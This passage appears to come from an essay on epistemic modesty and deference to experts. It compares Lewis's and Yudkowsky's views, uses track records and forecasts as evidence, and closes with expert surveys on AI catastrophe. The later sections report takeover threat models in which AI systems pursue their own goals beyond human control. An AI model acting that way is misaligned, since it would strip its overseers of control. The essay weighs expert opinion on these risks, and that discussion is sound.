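Most epistemologists reject views as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should defer to them and abandon strong modesty. Lewis admits that he has only partial answers to this objection. One is that these epistemologists may mean that you are entitled to keep your opinion, not that keeping it will make you more accurate. Another is that many other theories, including theories about how to act under moral uncertainty, also run into trouble when applied to themselves. A rule of ignoring all disagreement avoids the problem, but anyone who followed it would learn nothing from other people's opinions, even in everyday cases like the neighbours' bins. Lewis settles for being modest about everything except modesty, and concedes that this is inelegant.

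Without some such exception, the rule leads to a contradiction. Suppose Adam follows it and moves from 0.8 to 0.6. He then learns that most epistemologists reject the rule, so the rule itself requires him to doubt it. Those doubts are a reason to move back towards 0.8, but the rule still requires 0.6. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concluded that a rule of deferring to peers gives incoherent advice unless it exempts disagreements about disagreement. Elga compares this exemption to a consumer magazine rating itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors could do this without favouritism, because ranking a rival first would mean telling readers to trust ratings that might contradict the magazine's own.

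Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, objects to the exemption because the usual arguments for deferring, including the argument from symmetry, apply just as well to disagreements about deference. If Lewis is no more likely to be right about a tree than an equally good botanist, he is no more likely to be right about modesty than an equally good epistemologist. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, argues that anyone who claims the exemption must think themselves unusually reliable or lucky on this one question, although they reason about it in the same fallible way as about the rest of philosophy.

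Christensen nevertheless thinks the self-defeat objection proves too much. Suppose you reach a conclusion after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have studied the question at length and independently concluded the opposite. You should clearly become less confident. But the principle behind this advice could also apply to itself, so the objection would rule out that principle too.

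Christensen's own answer is that two sound ideals can conflict: taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and keeping your beliefs in line with what you think the evidence supports. Once Adam doubts the rule, he can't fully satisfy both. On this view, nobody should expect a simple formula for how far to defer. That is awkward for Lewis, because strong modesty is close to being one.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, makes the objection to all such views, and Justin defends them. Justin grants that it is still an open question whether evidence of your own unreliability should change your beliefs at all, but thinks that if it should, deferring to peers probably follows.

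The objection weakens Lewis's strong thesis more than it weakens the case for deference in general. By his own standards he can't be very confident of the strong version, and he allows that a proper solution might favour something milder. But although a rule about disagreement may have to exempt itself to be consistent, it does not have to exempt physics, so Lewis's exemption doesn't help someone who rejects the consensus there.

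### Choosing the experts

Lewis supposes that in the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have denied that explosives vastly more powerful than any then in use would soon exist, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said they would. You would need to know some physics to see that the question was really about nuclear physics, and therefore which group to follow. Philosophers of religion raise a similar problem, because they have studied the arguments about God most closely, yet Lewis discounts their theism.

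Lewis suggests some ways to choose between the two groups without mastering the subject. If they have talked, you can see which one changed its mind. If they haven't, you can look for a third party that heard both. For example, the American and German governments both acted as though the physicists might be right. You can also divide the question into smaller ones. Some astronomers who once thought space travel impossible agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration it needed, but they were not experts on whether an engine could produce it. You might use your own judgement to work out which smaller questions matter, and defer to different experts on each.

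These methods would have been hard to use in 1942. The bomb projects were secret, so an ordinary inquirer could not have consulted the physicists or known what the governments had decided. Lewis also sees that people can reach whatever answer they already favour by choosing which experts to defer to. He imagines a Christian who accepts that scientists are the experts on whether Jesus could have risen naturally, but says the real question is whether Jesus rose supernaturally, and that philosophers of religion are the experts on that.

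A commenter on Lewis's essay argued that bad reasoning on the disputed question is a reason to stop treating someone as a peer. The commenter had studied the philosophy of vagueness less than many philosophers who hold a theory called supervaluationism, but he found the theory extremely implausible and thought he could explain where they went wrong. He asked why a blunder on this question can't count against someone's reliability if a blunder on an earlier question does.

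Lewis replied that you should lose confidence in your own reasons instead, because demoting everyone who disagrees entrenches your mistakes. A crackpot who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could use the same method to conclude that mathematicians are fools. *Reflection and disagreement* (Elga, 2007) had similarly argued that it would be absurd to decide you are better than an adviser merely by noting each time you disagree and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. If Adam assumed he was right in seventy of every hundred disagreements with Beatrice, his record would soon look impressive even though nobody had checked who was right.

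Even so, Lewis's rule is too strict if it forbids you to learn anything from how a peer argues. Suppose a doctor defends a sleeping pill by appealing to homeopathy. You can trust her less on the pill, because your reasons for rejecting homeopathy don't depend on your view of the pill. Justin defends a principle of this kind, which requires you to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. The commenter's case against the supervaluationists looks weaker, because they dispute the very reasoning he would use to demote them.

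### Impressions and all-things-considered credences

If everybody defers, they may end up deferring to one another's deference. Lewis shows this by adding a third peer, Charlie, whose own reading of the evidence puts the chance of an oak at 0.4. Beatrice has already moved from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, who has stayed at 0.8. Charlie should average what the three of them made of the evidence:

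(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.53

But he hears only Beatrice's revised figure, so he calculates:

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

Half of Beatrice's 0.6 came from Adam, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times. In a large community, such errors could sustain a consensus that few members would have reached alone.

Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. An *impression* is the credence you reach from your own reading of the evidence, and an *all-things-considered credence* is the one you hold after also weighing other people's opinions. Beatrice should tell Charlie that her impression is 0.4 and her all-things-considered credence is 0.6. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more useful to publish, since other people can combine it with their own. The all-things-considered credence is mainly for your own decisions. The two are hard to keep separate in practice because decisions are often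 public. Others may mistake a donor who follows the consensus for one more person who examined the charity and approved.

The distinction also helps answer the objection that modest people free-ride on the work of others. If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence, and the experts' mistakes would never be corrected. Lewis replies that a researcher can develop a minority theory and argue for it in public while still expecting it to be wrong. Suppose twenty researchers pursue twenty independent long shots, each with a 5% chance of success. Each should expect to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

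Lewis's example is the economist Scott Sumner, who defends unorthodox views on macroeconomics. Sumner describes himself as a worker ant who nudges the profession towards the truth by reaching conclusions independently of the consensus. But he says that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the policy that most economists favour, because he sees no objective reason to prefer his own view to Paul Krugman's. The commenter who raised the problem of vagueness found this very strange, arguing that if Sumner has no reason to prefer his view, he should stop believing it. In Lewis's terms, Sumner's theory is his impression, and he need not believe it all things considered.

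Lewis suspects that some people can't work this way, and that researchers who do groundbreaking work may generally have to be overconfident. His evidence is anecdotal, mainly that brilliant people often hold eccentric views. If he is right, he would want the community to limit the damage from overconfidence without admiring it, and to let calmer people judge the enthusiasts' findings.

Sumner's position is also easier than most. He can argue for his theory in papers and defer to the consensus on policy, so he seldom has to choose between his two credences. A researcher deciding which problem to spend ten years on has to act on one of them. The all-things-considered credence can still justify working on a problem if success would be valuable enough, but the researcher then has to spend the decade on something they expect to fail.

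## How dissent from experts has fared, including on AI risk

How strongly such a researcher should expect to fail depends on how often people who reject expert opinion turn out to be right. In the comments on his essay, Lewis reduced his dispute with Yudkowsky to two claims that Yudkowsky's position requires. The first is that careful outsiders would do better than experts on a fairly large number of questions. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which questions these are. If both claims are true, outsiders can bet confidently against experts. If either is false, Lewis thinks outsiders may still explore their own theories but should believe what the experts believe.

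The second claim is harder to establish. Suppose experts have gone wrong, in a way an outsider could spot, on one question in ten. An outsider notices 70% of these failures but also sees failure in 20% of the cases where the experts are fine. When he is convinced the experts are wrong, he has only a 28% chance of being right (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18)). This is roughly how Lewis sees the best contrarians. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but fail more often than not.

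Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought Yudkowsky and his circle had done very well when they dissented from experts, and that this was good evidence against modesty. He argued that useful ideas from probability theory and computer science can take decades to reach philosophers, so someone who imports them early may get ahead on several questions at once. Lewis thought the same record counted heavily against Yudkowsky. He said that experts on free will, quantum mechanics and animal consciousness usually found the rationalists' arguments crude, even when they shared the conclusions, and that academic decision theorists who had seen MIRI's work in their field were lukewarm about it at best.

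Lewis admitted that both stories fit these facts, since experts would be unimpressed whether the rationalists were overconfident or the field was diseased. Carl Shulman, who had advised Lewis on the essay, took a position in between. He credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions fail and had studied quantum mechanics carefully but not nutrition. Yudkowsky reports two of his own mistakes in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about obesity, which he now considers badly wrong, and he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

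### The Bank of Japan and the bright lamps

Yudkowsky opens the book with an example he calls cherry-picked. He had read economics bloggers who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he believed them over the Bank. One was Scott Sumner, an economist whom Lewis admires for his modesty. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was costing Japan trillions of dollars in growth. In 2013 the Bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that inflation-adjusted output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%, and he treats this as confirmation.

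Matthew Barnett later checked the official figures and published the results on LessWrong. Real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after the new governor arrived. He did not strongly disagree with Sumner about monetary policy, but he objected that the data did not support the confirmation Yudkowsky had claimed.

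Sumner replied that the new policy probably had helped. Unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of 2006, and Japan's working-age population was growing more slowly than before, so a steady trend in output could hide an improvement. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was too high. Another reader noted that inflation stayed low, so the Bank of Japan may never have gone as far as Yudkowsky wanted.

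Japan produced about $5 trillion a year at the time, so output would have had to run 5% below its potential for eight years to cost the country $2 trillion. Closing a gap that large should have had a visible effect. Yudkowsky may well have picked the right side, which is all he usually claims to do, but he overstated the stakes and misread the test. This matters for Lewis's second claim, because someone who judges his own successes too generously will overestimate his ability to spot expert failure. Yudkowsky's dissent was also mild because, as he notes, Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too.

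In his other main example, Yudkowsky described relieving one person's winter depression by filling a home with very bright lamps. He thought researchers had overlooked the obvious step of trying much more light. The book inspired a randomised trial, *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021). Thirty patients hung 40 to 70 bright LED bulbs in a room at home and were told to spend at least six hours a day there. Another 32 were told to sit in front of a standard light box for half an hour a day. After four weeks both groups had improved considerably, and by similar amounts.

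So the lamps seem to work about as well as the usual treatment, and patients can go about their day while using them. The trial does not show that they work better, but it was also a weak test of "much more light". The bulbs hung further away than the box, so on average only 1,400 to 1,800 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) reached patients' eyes, compared with 10,000 from the box. Over six hours, that is about twice the total light the box delivers in half an hour. Patients with brighter rooms improved more, but Sandkühler and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and by one reader's count only six patients reached the 2,000 lux that Yudkowsky had mentioned.

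Sandkühler and colleagues also say nobody had tested the idea because lighting a home this brightly was too expensive before recent advances in LEDs. Earlier studies had tried light rooms, but patients had to travel to them, usually at a clinic, and spent at most two hours there. The example still somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, because an outsider's idea led to a cheap and workable treatment, but it is poor evidence that the experts had been failing.

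### Forecasts that have come due

Yudkowsky chose both of those examples himself. Forecasts recorded in advance are harder to cherry-pick. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has scored those in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

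Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which fits Lewis's argument for averaging. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change, and even the medians did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. These simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

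The forecasters did badly on AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%. The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that nearly all the forecasters share. The choice of experts also matters, since the specialists were wrong by less.

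Yudkowsky had forecast the same feat. In November 2021 he debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered the training of AI systems from human feedback. Yudkowsky put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 8%. If we treat these as exactly 16% and 8%, the likelihood ratio is:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano made this calculation himself, but said that neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad, so it would be reasonable to change one's view very little. He had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. The systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the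 five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the gold-medal results partly reflected an unusual set of questions.

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky was dissenting from experts here. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%, whereas Christiano guessed that most AI academics would take his side rather than Yudkowsky's. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by about seven to one, but he also thought a gold was unlikely.

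People who do well on such forecasts can't easily claim authority about disaster either. In the tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The accuracy scores cover subjects as varied as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they may miss a skill specific to AI. But they give no reason to think that either the optimists or the pessimists about this century forecast better.

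### Who the experts on AI risk are

In 2017 Lewis saw the rationalists' early concern about AI as their one big win. A commenter complained that modesty would push him towards the views of AI researchers whose arguments for complacency he found weak. Lewis replied that he was willing to move towards the more sceptical researchers' views even if their arguments did not seem to justify it.

How far that would have moved him depends on who counts as an expert. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied whether people could control a much more capable one. Alignment researchers have studied this, but they often enter the field because they are already worried, much as believers may be drawn to the philosophy of religion. Professional forecasters have track records, though mostly on other questions.

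The groups give different answers. In 2022, the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to divide their probability among five possible outcomes of advanced AI. The median researcher put 5% on the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). A larger survey in 2023 asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

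In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to estimate the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans. The institute published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to publish their answers.

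| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

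These figures are only roughly comparable. A future in which AI takes control but kills few people would count as a disaster in the first and last rows but not in the middle two. A catastrophe that killed a fifth of humanity, but from which the rest recovered, would count only in the middle two.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. The audience for a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% before the event began. The wording of a question can also change the answers substantially, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of such surveys. Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained to Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged speculation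 about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Still, no group's median in the table is close to zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. Lewis advises little confidence in any answer when experts disagree, so someone who followed his advice today could not dismiss the risk or be nearly sure of disaster.

### How opinion has moved

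Prominent researchers have become more alarmed in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow progress if necessary. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

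Christiano's view is especially informative because he had argued against Yudkowsky in 2021. In November 2026 he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who organised the series, warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

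Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He puts it near 50% over three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

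These estimates are very high, but they differ from Yudkowsky's. He now thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano's 50% figure depends on what companies do, and he does not assume that a takeover would kill everyone. Experts have moved a long way towards accepting that the risk is serious, but few accept that disaster is nearly certain. Citing Christiano's warning as proof that they have come round to Yudkowsky's view confuses these two claims.

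The shift in expert opinion is evidence about the risk, but nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will end in disaster. Yudkowsky also made a narrower claim, that alignment deserved serious work when almost nobody was doing it, and many of the people whose silence once seemed to count against that claim now think it was right. Lewis concedes that modest people recognise such things late, because they wait for their peers to change their minds, but he thinks they gain more by avoiding false alarms. If Christiano is right about the next three years, however, a delay of a decade would have been very harmful.

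Even in 2017, the disagreement may have been less about probabilities than it seemed. One of Lewis's commenters cited a recent survey of AI researchers and argued that the researchers differed from effective altruists mainly in which risks they thought worth worrying about, since many researchers would ignore a risk below about 10%. If so, a modest person could have accepted the researchers' estimates and still worked on alignment, because even a small chance of losing everything may justify spending a career trying to prevent it.

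### Working in a field with few experts

Yudkowsky tells researchers who find an empty field to ask whether bad incentives have kept others away, as he thinks they did with alignment before 2015. If so, the problem is worth looking into, but that doesn't show that the researcher's own solution is good.

Lewis's advice deals with that gap. He has worked on catastrophic biological risks, a field with few established experts, and he thinks someone in that position can still use expert opinion on related subjects. For example, when he estimated how much ill health a doctor prevents, he was reassured that his low figure agreed with the expert view that medicine had contributed only modestly to improvements in health. He also suggests imagining that many people at least as reasonable as you had studied the same problem, and asking whether they would agree with you. He became less confident in his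 estimate about doctors because he suspected that an expert could have applied his statistical methods better, and because he knew that reasonable people often distrust those methods in other applications.

Because the researcher has to supply the imaginary peers' objections, this exercise is unlikely to reveal a mistake that the researcher can't see. It worked for Lewis because he knew how real people had reacted to similar methods. An alignment researcher could likewise find out how computer-security specialists or decision theorists treat similar arguments, or better still, show them a draft. Lewis does this when he thinks he has found something new in philosophy, and he suspects that most such discoveries are misunderstandings or already published.

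He also worries that in a young field the first few people can fix its assumptions for everyone who follows. Another of his commenters simulated a similar problem, in which people take turns to guess a cow's weight and each blends their own estimate with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the group approached the right answer. Individual guesses were usually most accurate when about 78% of the blend came from the average and the rest from the person's own estimate. The exact figure depends on the model, but a small field has few independent estimates to begin with, and deference reduces them further.

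Lewis thought that effective altruists and rationalists were too dismissive of outside experts and too deferential to a few of their own leaders. A newcomer to alignment who agreed would treat Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster as one informed opinion among many. Yudkowsky would also object to the newcomer adopting his view merely because he holds it, and would want them to examine the argument and write down what it predicts.
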